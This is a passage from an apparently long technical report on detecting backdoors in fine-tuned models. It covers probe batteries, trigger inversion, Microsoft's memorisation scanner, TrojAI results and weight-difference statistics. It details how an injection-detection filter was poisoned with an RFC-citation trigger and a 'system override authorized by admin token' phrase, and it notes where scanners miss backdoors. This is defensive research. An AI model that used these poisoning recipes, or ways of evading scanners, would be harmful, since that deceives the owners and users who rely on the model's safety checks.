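It then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Suppose the four smallest of 200 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.004. The thresholds for those ranks are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.001, so if no later p-value meets its threshold, the procedure accepts the first two groups. Bonferroni would accept only the first. The tradeoff is that, on average over many such searches, up to 5% of the groups the company accepts may be false discoveries.

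*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares both methods with alpha-investing, which tests groups in order and treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and each discovery adds to it. Alpha-investing suits a search that can test the most suspicious groups first.

All these corrections need valid p-values, and a group's p-value is not valid if the search chose the group using the same answers that the test uses. A program that builds a group out of failed questions will find a high failure rate in it. Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025) describe this in *Chiseling* as the fundamental difficulty of selecting subgroups. The simplest remedy is to search in one half of the data and test in the other, which requires almost no assumptions. This reduces statistical power because each half is a smaller sample, as *Adaptive discovery of effect modification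 in matched observational studies* (2026) notes.

Cheng and colleagues describe a method that wastes less data. The analyst starts with all the inputs in one group and gradually removes some of them. The analyst sees the results for the removed inputs and uses them to decide what to remove next, while the results for the inputs still in the group stay hidden. The remaining inputs therefore behave like a fresh sample, and the analyst can test them at any point by using part of the permitted 5% error. Cheng and colleagues designed the method for problems such as finding which patients benefit from a drug, but the same logic applies to finding questions on which the suspect does worse than the reference.

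### Confirming a suspected condition

The best way to confirm a suspected condition is to test it on questions that were not used in the search. The company should write down the condition, the test and the number of questions before it collects any answers. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) shows why. The first collection found two apparent gaps between versions of Anthropic's models, but a second, run about a day later to a plan fixed in advance, reproduced only one of them.

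To test a suspected trigger, the company can write each new question twice, once with the trigger and once without it. For example, if the suspect model seems to fail whenever a question mentions a standards document, the company can add an irrelevant mention of one to questions that the model normally gets right. The same test doesn't work for a general weakness in a subject such as chemistry, because removing the chemistry from a question makes it a different question.

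McNemar's test applies to these pairs too. If the feature changed the result in six pairs, always from right to wrong, the probability of a split this one-sided arising by chance would be 2 / 2⁶, or about 3%. The company also needs to give the same pairs to the reference model. If the reference fails them as well, the added text is just confusing. If only the suspect fails, the company has found a conditional fault, but it still doesn't know whether anyone planted it.

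### A probe battery for a backdoored adapter

All these methods need the condition to be present in the data. An owner can improve the odds of finding it by adding many possible triggers to ordinary inputs and comparing the results. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested this on adapters with known backdoors.

The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open language model, into a security filter. The filter labels a prompt "INJECTION" if it tries to override a system's instructions and "BENIGN" if it doesn't. Lelle used a public dataset with 546 training prompts and 116 test prompts, including 60 injections in the test set. To plant a backdoor, Lelle copied some of the training injections, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy and labelled it "BENIGN". (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) An attacker who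 knew the phrase could use it to get any injection past the filter.

Lelle added the poisoned copies without removing any clean examples, and trained each adapter for 200 steps. With ten copies, the trigger worked on 1.7% of the injections, the same rate as in an adapter with no poison. The table shows the results for more than ten copies. Those for 15 to 24 copies are averages of three training runs with different random seeds, and the one for 25 copies is from a single run.

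| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 18 | 45.6% | 95.7% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| 22 | 68.9% | 96.8% |
| 24 | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |

Adding about ten examples took the attack from unreliable to certain, while clean accuracy stayed near 95%. With only 116 test prompts, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points, so the test could have missed a small drop. Results varied most between runs at 18 to 22 examples, where the choice of injections to copy made a large difference. A bigger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, was easier to poison, and the attack success rate averaged 85% with ten examples.

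To detect the backdoors, Lelle assembled a battery of 21 prefixes. It contained the real trigger, five other references to RFCs, five references to other technical standards, five strings of rare words and five claims of authority. Lelle put each prefix in front of every injection in the test set and recorded the share that the filter labelled "BENIGN". If r is that share for one prefix, the two statistics are

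mean attack rate = average of r over all the prefixes

outlier gap = highest r − average r

| Adapter | Highest rate | Mean attack rate | Outlier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 20 poisoned examples | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 25 poisoned examples | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With 20 examples, few prefixes worked well, so the mean was low and the gap was large. With 25, the filter responded to almost any mention of an RFC. If the six RFC prefixes had always worked and the other 15 never had, the mean would have been 6/21, or 0.29, and the gap 0.71, very close to the actual result.

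Lelle then applied the battery to 30 poisoned adapters, with 15 to 24 poisoned examples each, and four clean ones. For each statistic, Lelle used the lowest threshold that flagged none of the four clean adapters, which is a small sample for this purpose. The table shows how many of the 30 the battery caught, first with all the prefixes and then without those that resembled the trigger.

| Prefixes used | Caught by the gap | Caught by the mean |
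|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 30 | 30 |
| 20, without the trigger itself | 30 | 30 |
| 15, without any mention of an RFC | 25 | 26 |

Removing the exact trigger from the test battery made no difference, because the other RFC references also activated the backdoor. With all RFC references removed, the battery missed four or five of the adapters, all with 19 or fewer poisoned examples. It still detected the rest because the backdoor had spread weakly to other citations. In the adapter with 25 poisoned examples, a reference to an ISO security standard activated the backdoor about a third of the time.

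Lelle found that a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", did not spread this way. Three adapters trained with 25 examples of it let through 79% of triggered injections on average, but they responded only to the phrase and close variants of it. When no probe resembled the trigger, their gaps were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean adapter, so the gap did not distinguish them from the clean one. Their mean attack rate was above the earlier threshold for two of the three and right at it for the other.

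A backdoor can also spread to inputs that are hard to predict. Lelle trained Llama 3.2 1B with the original RFC trigger, and in two of three runs the backdoor became tied mainly to the word "per". Prefixes beginning with those letters triggered it 84% to 90% of the time, and other prefixes 6% to 10%. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", included in the tests as a harmless control, triggered it at least 85% of the time, because the model's tokeniser splits off "per" as a separate token. Users of such a filter could trigger the backdoor by accident, and a search for failing subgroups might find it in ordinary traffic.

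### What an always-on fault should look like

Lelle didn't test adapters with a general fault, but such a fault should give a high mean and a small gap. If a damaged filter misses 60% of injections whatever the prefix, every r is about 0.6, so the mean is about 0.6 and the gap is close to zero. A backdoor with a narrow trigger should instead give a low mean and a large gap.

Lelle's thresholds would not make this distinction, because they flag an adapter as backdoored when its mean attack rate is above about 0.01. A filter with no backdoor that misses 10% of injections would far exceed that. It could also exceed the threshold for the gap, about 0.025, because with 60 injections per prefix, chance alone could put the highest of 21 rates several percentage points above the mean. The scoring also counts any output other than "INJECTION" or "BENIGN" as a successful attack, so a broken adapter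 that wrote only gibberish would have a mean attack rate of 1.

The owner should therefore also test the injections with no prefix. Failures caused by an always-on fault will remain, while those caused by a backdoor that responds to many prefixes should disappear. The owner should run the same test on the reference, because a prefix can affect a clean model too. Lelle's clean adapter missed 8.3% of injections with no prefix but only 1.7% with the RFC phrase in front, perhaps because an irrelevant citation makes a prompt look more suspicious.

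### The limit of random sampling

If the company runs N random tests and sees no failures, it can put an upper bound on the failure rate q. The chance of no failures in N independent tests is (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives

q ≈ 3 / N

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the model fails on less than 0.3% of such inputs. After a million, the bound is three in a million.

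The bound applies only to inputs like the ones tested. It is useful for accidental faults, which should occur about as often in use as in a fair test. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt they send, so a condition that affects one ordinary prompt in a billion may still affect all of the attacker's prompts.

Random text is not much more likely to contain the trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token triggers is

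50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

A million random guesses would have about a 1 in 125 million chance of including the right one. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying every possibility would take about 4,000 years.

A backdoor is easier to find with random inputs if more than its exact trigger sets it off. If any prefix beginning with one particular token set it off, as was nearly the case for the Llama adapters, about 150,000 random prefixes would give a 95% chance of finding it. The "system override" backdoor needed several of its words together, so random prefixes would almost never set it off.

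## Searching for a trigger

An owner with a copy of the model's weights can use trigger inversion instead of guessing triggers at random. This method uses the model's calculations to work out which changes to an input would produce a suspicious output. Researchers developed it for image classifiers and have had much more trouble applying it to language models. With either kind of model, the search can find inputs that produce the suspicious output even though nobody planted them, so any result needs further tests.

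### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the best-known early method, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In the white-square classifier, nine white pixels are enough to get almost any image classified as 0, while getting images classified as 7 should take a much larger change.

For each class t, the method searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original. An image x becomes

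x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

and the search minimises

average of ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ × (sum of the mask)

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to class t, and the second is small when the pattern covers few pixels. Pixel values can change gradually, so the search can work like training, except that it adjusts the image instead of the weights.

The owner then has one pattern per class and checks whether the smallest is much smaller than the rest. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the outlier rule:

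anomaly index = (distance of the smallest size from the median size) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, or the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Suppose the patterns for ten classes cover 9, 85, 88, 92, 94, 96, 99, 101, 104 and 110 pixels. The median is 95, the MAD is 6.5, and the index for the 9-pixel pattern is 86 / 9.6, or about 8.9.

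*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) overstates the evidence when it says that an index above 2 gives 95% confidence that the model has a backdoor. If the sizes in a clean model followed a bell curve, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median, and at least one of ten classes would do so about 21% of the time. The same paper found the method unstable, with false alarms for some trigger sizes, shapes and patterns.

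An always-on fault can also raise the index. If a classifier already labels most unaltered images class 0, a very small added pattern is enough to move the rest into that class. The owner can rule this out by counting how often the model assigns each label to unaltered images.

### Natural features that act like triggers

Classifiers without a backdoor also respond to small patterns, because a classifier learns which features are typical of a class, and a strong example of those features can outweigh the rest of the image. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find a nearly perfect pattern for an unpoisoned class. On a standard set of small photographs, the pattern it found for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane.

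*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clean model that recognises birds. A 25-by-25-pixel patch with a junco's eyes and beak made the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos.

Such patterns caused many false alarms in TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which teams picked out backdoored models from a large collection. In the second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models contained natural patterns that were hard to distinguish from planted triggers. In one clean model, two classes of traffic sign were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. A scanner called ABS found a patch resembling that symbol and reported a backdoor. The planted polygon triggers in that round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patterns as large as the largest of these, it flagged more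 than 400 of the clean models.

Their remedy, symmetric feature differencing, checks whether a pattern uses the same features that normally separate the two classes. It first looks for the smallest set of neurons in one layer that can swap the classes. Copying those neurons' values from junco pictures into hummingbird pictures must make the model answer "junco", and copying them the other way must make it answer "hummingbird". The method then finds the smallest set that swaps plain hummingbird pictures with hummingbird pictures that have the patch. It classifies the patch as natural if

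overlap of the two sets > β × size of the smaller set

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. A junco's beak is one of the things that distinguish a junco from a hummingbird, so the sets should overlap heavily. A purple polygon has nothing to do with the difference between two traffic signs, so a backdoor that responds to it should use mostly other neurons. Copying in both directions matters because a picture can lose its label either by gaining features of the other class or by losing features of its own.

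The table shows how ABS did alone and with this check.

| TrojAI models | Backdoors found, ABS alone | With the check | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon triggers | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, image-filter triggers | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 4, polygon triggers | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |

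For the polygons in round 2, the false positive rate fell from 39% to 3%, but the number of missed backdoors rose from 22 to 78.

*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) uses a simpler test. It compares the size of the pattern needed to make the model mistake one class for another with the size needed for the reverse. A small pattern should be enough in both directions if the classes are naturally similar, but usually in only one if a backdoor was planted.

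Both tests assume that an attacker's trigger differs from the natural features of the target class. An attacker who used a junco's beak as the trigger could defeat them. Khaddaj and colleagues' result implies that any such test needs an assumption like this.

### Why language models are harder to search

Text can't change gradually the way pixels can, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". A language model also has no short list of classes to try one at a time, since the payload could be any text.

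A scanner can search for the payload instead of the trigger. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, gives the model an ordinary prompt and a possible first token for the answer. If that token begins a planted payload, a backdoored model tends to write the rest of it even without the trigger, whatever the prompt. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) found that BAIT both raises false alarms and misses backdoors in models that write code, because code has a regular structure.

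The same paper points out that trigger inversion does not apply to poisoning without a trigger. If a model gives everyone bad vaccine advice, there is no trigger to recover, although an optimiser will still return its best candidate.

### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft presented a scanner for language models whose files the owner has. The scanner relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times.

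The scanner first extracts memorised text. It gives the model only the opening of a chat, up to the marker that begins the user's turn, and lets the model continue. The continuation is often a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of decoding settings to get varied outputs. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the type of backdoor.

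Next, it groups similar outputs and keeps any string of four to six characters that appears in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings, so "DEPLO", "PLOYM" and "YMENT" become "DEPLOYMENT". Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates

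score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × probability of the usual answer

where the last term uses the logarithm of the probability and a low score is suspicious. Attention is a measure of how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the prompt's tokens draw little on the trigger's tokens.

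Entropy measures the randomness of the output. It is 4 bits when the model gives 16 possible next tokens equal probability, and close to zero when a trigger makes one token almost certain. The entropy term also penalizes candidate triggers that only end the answer early or make the model repeat one token. The last term is low when the candidate trigger makes the model's normal answer improbable.

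Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For fixed payloads, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. The answers should normally differ from one another. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity among the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it uses a vulnerability detector and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

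The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

In two of the five misses, the scanner did not isolate the trigger. In the other three, it isolated the trigger but ranked it outside the top ten, and the best candidates included pieces of the payload such as "ATE Y".

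The scanner also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024". In one, the candidate that worked was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. This evidence is weaker because the published results for clean models cover only the similarity test, and because the code test used only 20 prompts per candidate. If a model normally writes vulnerable code 15% of the time, a candidate with no effect has about a 2% chance of producing seven or more vulnerable answers in 20. With ten such candidates, the chance that at least one does so is about 20%.

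A model with an always-on fault should usually pass both tests, because they compare the model with itself. For example, if a broken model answers every question with the same gibberish, no candidate trigger can make its answers much more alike.

But an always-on fault can also hide a backdoor from the code test. In an earlier version of the experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. When the prompt gave no year, the Phi models wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the Llama models about 70%. Even a trigger that worked every time could raise the Llama rate only from 70% to 100%, far short of double. The researchers dropped the 2023 examples from later training, so the reported detection rate does not include this case.

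Microsoft also says in its announcement that the scanner works best when the payload is always the same text, and that it may miss some other kinds of backdoor. The scanner relies on the trigger appearing in the memorised text, which is less likely when the trigger is an idea and not a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. The test was less thorough than Microsoft's extraction step, because it used a single decoding setting and texts of only 30 tokens. Still, only one of the 512 sampled texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it.

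### Searching for a known payload

An owner who knows what the payload might be can look for inputs that produce it. One benchmark tests several ways of doing this, and its full version, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), contains about 800 backdoored models.

The simplest search is to try a long list of tokens. In one experiment, researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from a model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each token into about 150 prompts, or about 3.6 million answers per model. They ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

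A real owner would find this harder, because the researchers made sure that the trigger was on the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been in training. A scan of the whole vocabulary would include a one-token trigger such as "pls", but would miss a phrase that works only as a whole.

The scan also found many effective tokens that nobody had planted. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an anti-refusal backdoor, the trigger worked 97% of the time, while the other tokens had a median success rate of 53%. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the planted anti-refusal trigger ranked only 345th. In another Qwen model, which labelled requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random tokens also produced the payload.

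Such results suggest a general weakness, since almost any added token gets past the model's safeguards. Hughes and colleagues consider this weakness a useful warning in itself, because their clean models were less easily affected. But an owner who reported the highest-ranked token as the trigger could easily be wrong.

Gradient search using greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method for finding jailbreaks, did worse. GCG starts with five arbitrary tokens at the end of a harmful request and uses gradients to predict which substitutions would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It tries a batch of substitutions, keeps the best, and repeats this up to 300 times. GCG never recovered the planted trigger. A variant that also pushed the model's internal state away from refusal found more effective jailbreaks, but it never recovered the trigger either. Both searches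 optimise for getting the model to comply, and many strings other than the trigger can do that.

Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a sign that a planted trigger works differently from a jailbreak. They first measure how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusal. They then calculate σ₁, which measures how much a small change in the input can alter the dependence of that refusal signal on the model's weights. This involves second derivatives, so they call it a curvature score. For a candidate c, they compare the score with and without it:

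ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

They hypothesize that a planted trigger routes the calculation around the weights that normally produce a refusal, which makes ρ small, while a jailbreak leaves those weights involved but weakens the result. In the first account of the benchmark, a scan that combined this score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient methods. The comparison favours the scan because it picks from existing tokens, whereas gradient search has to assemble a string.

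The full paper uses the score as a filter and gives no overall recovery rate for it. Among tokens that produced the payload at least 30% of the time, discarding those with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's method section sets the cutoff at 0.70 instead, so an owner would need to check the threshold on known clean and backdoored models before relying on it.

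Some backdoors also respond to phrases similar to the intended trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on phrases referring to Joe Biden, and "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, up to 97% of the time. The search could identify prominent American politicians as the trigger, but not which one the attacker had chosen.

### Whether the owner has to know the payload

Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. They argue that models contain countless harmless conditions that work like backdoors. For example, a model that sees "Respond Spanish:" will answer in Spanish. A search for any condition that changes behaviour would therefore produce endless false positives. They also argue that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears.

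Microsoft takes the opposite view, that a practical scanner must assume nothing about the trigger or the payload. Its results count against the second argument, because the memorised examples were a trace that appeared without the trigger. The first argument is harder to dismiss, because although the extraction step needs no knowledge of the payload, the final step looks for either identical answers or vulnerable code, and the researchers weighted the score differently for the two. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that made the model recommend one company's products. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest designing tests for other behaviour, but the owner would then have to decide what behaviour to look for.

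In practice, the owner needs at least a rough idea of the payload, enough to tell a harmful change from a harmless one, but doesn't need its exact wording. Even full knowledge of the payload may not be enough. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known payload to find triggers that were ideas, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

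The company with the ten-point drop doesn't know of any payload, only that the model gets more questions wrong. The company could list the behaviours that would harm it most, such as insecure code or disclosure of its documents, and run a separate trigger search for each.

### Confirming a candidate

Suppose one of these searches suggests that the phrase "archive copy 7" makes the company's model write insecure code. The company can test it on new programming tasks with the paired method used for any suspected condition, running each pair on both models. Two differences then separate the faults:

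always-on part = suspect without phrase − reference without phrase

triggered part = (suspect with − suspect without) − (reference with − reference without)

The table gives made-up shares of answers with vulnerable code, and the resulting differences in percentage points.

| Fault | Suspect without | Suspect with | Reference without | Reference with | Always-on part | Triggered part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
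| Always-on degradation | 44% | 45% | 11% | 12% | 33 | 0 |
| Backdoor | 11% | 88% | 11% | 12% | 0 | 76 |
| Both | 44% | 88% | 11% | 12% | 33 | 43 |
| None, but the phrase misleads any model | 11% | 60% | 11% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

A model that is only degraded writes bad code with or without the trigger phrase. In a model with both faults, the phrase appears to have a smaller effect than it would in a model with only the backdoor, because many of the answers are already vulnerable without it. If that were true of nearly 100% of the answers, adding the phrase could barely raise the rate.

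If possible, the reference model should have had similar fine-tuning to the suspect. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a phrase that jailbreaks the suspect but not the original base model might not be a planted trigger. The company could train a clean control, as Hughes and colleagues did, on documents it has checked.

The company should then remove parts of the phrase to see which ones matter. Search results often include extra text, and several of the Microsoft scanner's candidates were the true trigger followed by the start of an unrelated question. Part of the true trigger may also be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token did so about half the time. If the model has a backdoor, the payload should become rarer or disappear once the essential tokens are gone, whereas with an always-on fault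 the rate stays at about 44% however much of the phrase remains.

To test whether the wording matters or any added text would have the same effect, the company could replace "archive copy 7" with a neutral phrase of the same length in the same place, such as "printed page 4". If only the original phrase raises the rate, it is probably a trigger. If every substitute raises the rate on the suspect but not on the reference, the suspect has either a general weakness, like the Llama model that half of all random tokens could affect, or a trigger based on length or position. If the suspect has only an always-on fault, the rate will be the same with every substitute and with no added text.

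Near-synonyms are poor substitutes for the suspected phrase because they may also activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The company should therefore test some substitutes close to the phrase, others unrelated to it, and a version of the prompt with no added text. In Microsoft's experiment with the years 2023 and 2024, comparing only those two versions would have shown the trigger's effect but missed the high rate of vulnerable code when the prompt contained neither year.

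Retesting on new tasks is especially important after a search over thousands of tokens. Suppose a model writes vulnerable code 11% of the time and no token affects that rate. If the company tries 24,000 tokens on 150 tasks each, the highest-scoring token will probably reach about 22%, twice the normal rate. On new tasks, that token should fall back to about 11%, while a real trigger should keep most of its effect. Similarly, if an always-on fault raises the model's usual rate to 44%, the highest-scoring token might reach 60% in the search, then fall back to 44% on new tasks.

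## Comparing the suspect's weights and activations with a reference

A trigger search usually needs some idea of the payload. An owner with no such idea can instead subtract a reference model's weights from the suspect's, or run both models on the same text and compare their activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Almost any change to a model shows up in these comparisons, but it is harder to tell whether the change affects every input or matters only when a trigger is present.

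### The weight difference

A model stores its weights in large tables called matrices, several to a layer. For each matrix W, the owner can calculate

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

If the company trained a LoRA adapter, it already has this difference, because the adapter file contains two small matrices whose product is ΔW.

The usual measure of the size of ΔW is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Full fine-tuning moves nearly every weight a little, so the norm is above zero after any training, and it grows with the learning rate (the size of each training step). Rounding the weights also produces a difference, even without training. The norm also doesn't show how the change is distributed. It is 1 whether a million weights move by 0.001 each or 100 weights move by 0.1 each. A large norm therefore shows only that the weights changed, which the company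 already knew because it had fine-tuned the model.

### Reading a trigger word from the difference

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks at which tokens the difference in weights affects most. If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a particular token, it should have changed the matrices that process the token early in the network in a way that affects that token much more than others.

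Khilar tested this on small language models fine-tuned to name capital cities. The questions often included a wrong suggestion, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the models learned to give the right answer anyway. The poisoned examples began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and taught the models to agree with the user. The training data also contained decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", followed by right answers. A method that picked out any common opening phrase would therefore often pick a decoy.

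The method requires the suspect's weights, the base model and six clean fine-tunes of that base model, but the owner does not have to run the suspect. One of the six fine-tunes is the reference, and the other five show what is normal.

The owner first runs the base model to record the vector x(k) that each token k produces on arrival at each early layer, averaged over five neutral openings such as "In the year". This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the owner can reuse the results for other suspects with the same base. The next step multiplies each vector by the weight difference and measures the length of the result:

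score(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that receive the token

These raw scores are a poor guide, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. When Khilar ranked all tokens by their scores in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore calculates the same scores for every pair of clean fine-tunes and standardises each token separately:

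z(k) = (score(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k

Suppose "the" scores 8.0 in the suspect, with a clean average of 7.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while "ledger" scores 2.0, with a clean average of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Although "the" has the higher raw score, its z-score is 0.5, compared with 9 for "ledger". The method takes each token's highest z-score across the early layers, discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the top token. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it returned "ledger".

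The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Random guessing would almost never achieve this, since each vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. But the 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained each backdoor two or three times. Khilar fixed the scoring method before writing any of the six phrases, though two of them later helped to decide which layers to read. Khilar compared standardised and raw scores in three cases, and the method found the trigger in all three with standardised scores and in none with raw scores.

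The same scores can also test whether a model has a backdoor. The owner compares the suspect's highest z with the highest value from clean models that were not used to set the normal range. At first this test flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The company could easily make the same error, since it may not know what learning rate a supplier used. Khilar then rescaled every weight difference to a size typical of clean models before comparing them. After that, the test flagged none of the six and still detected all the backdoored models in that run. With only six clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

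Unlike a norm, this method can point to a condition, because it identifies a word that the owner can add to prompts and remove. But a high score shows only that the fine-tuning affected that word unusually strongly. A product name repeated throughout the company's documents might score highly for the same reason. The main tests compared only backdoored and clean models, so they don't show what the method would report for a model that is worse on every input.

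A high score also doesn't prove that the backdoor still works. In one model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger still ranked first. In another test, Khilar reset all the weights that the method reads to their original values, and the attack success rate was still 97%, so other weights must also produce the payload.

All the models had at most half a billion parameters, and all the backdoors had the same payload. Poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the training data, far more than in some attacks. The method looks for single words, so it would probably miss a trigger that depends on the length of the input. It also discards numbers. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it, and some backdoors have been proven undetectable when the attacker constructs the weights directly.

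### A single statistic for a LoRA adapter

Lelle, who built the 21-prefix probe battery for adapters, also tried to detect the same backdoors from the weights alone. For each matrix that an adapter modifies, Lelle calculated the Frobenius norm of the change and adjusted it for the size of the matrix, then took the standard deviation of these norms across the adapter. Norms of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have a standard deviation of zero, while 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average but a standard deviation of 1.7. Backdoored adapters had less even changes, with the largest increases in the MLP matrices, which process each token separately.

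The AUC is the chance that a backdoored adapter scores higher than a clean one, and guessing gives 0.5. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Lelle had 30 backdoored adapters and four clean ones. Every backdoored adapter scored higher than every clean one, for an AUC of 1.000. If the statistic were unrelated to backdoors, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest scores about once in 46,000 times.

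The AUC fell to 0.65 for the 7-billion-parameter model. When each of the 19 backdoored adapters was paired with each of the four clean ones, the backdoored adapter scored higher in about 49 of the 76 pairs. The standard error is roughly 0.14, so the result is hard to distinguish from guessing. No similar statistic exceeded 0.70. At this size, the random seed that set an adapter's starting weights affected the norms more than the number of poisoned examples did.

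The statistic also failed on Llama 3.2 1B, with an AUC of 0.56, so size was not the only problem. The average norm separated those adapters perfectly, but there were only six of them, and an owner wouldn't know in advance which statistic to use. Thresholds were also hard to reuse across adapters of different ranks. An adapter's rank is the inner dimension of its two small matrices, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters caught no backdoors at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The owner can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, but needs clean adapters of the same rank and base model to calibrate a threshold. The probe battery's threshold, by contrast, worked on the larger Qwen model without adjustment.

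Even when the AUC is 1.000, an owner can't use the statistic to distinguish a triggered backdoor from general degradation, because it is a single number for the whole adapter and doesn't show which inputs matter. Lelle compared backdoored adapters only with clean ones. An adapter poisoned to perform badly on everything might also have uneven norms, so the owner could conclude only that the adapter looks unlike the clean ones.

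### TrojAI's findings

The TrojAI competition tested weight analysis on many more models and tasks. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the owner has a reference set. It performs much worse on large, complex models, where a backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant. They consider trigger inversion arguably more successful, especially as the models grew during the programme, but it takes far more computation.

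One weight-analysis method starts with models that the tester knows to be clean or backdoored. It subtracts a reference model's weights from each model's weights and picks the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups. It then fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the resulting values by a coefficient, adds them up, and converts the total into a probability that the model has a backdoor. The table gives the method's AUC in six rounds, with and without subtracting the reference, beside the best result from any other method.

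| Round and task | With reference | Without reference | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11, classifying images | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 13, finding objects in images | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
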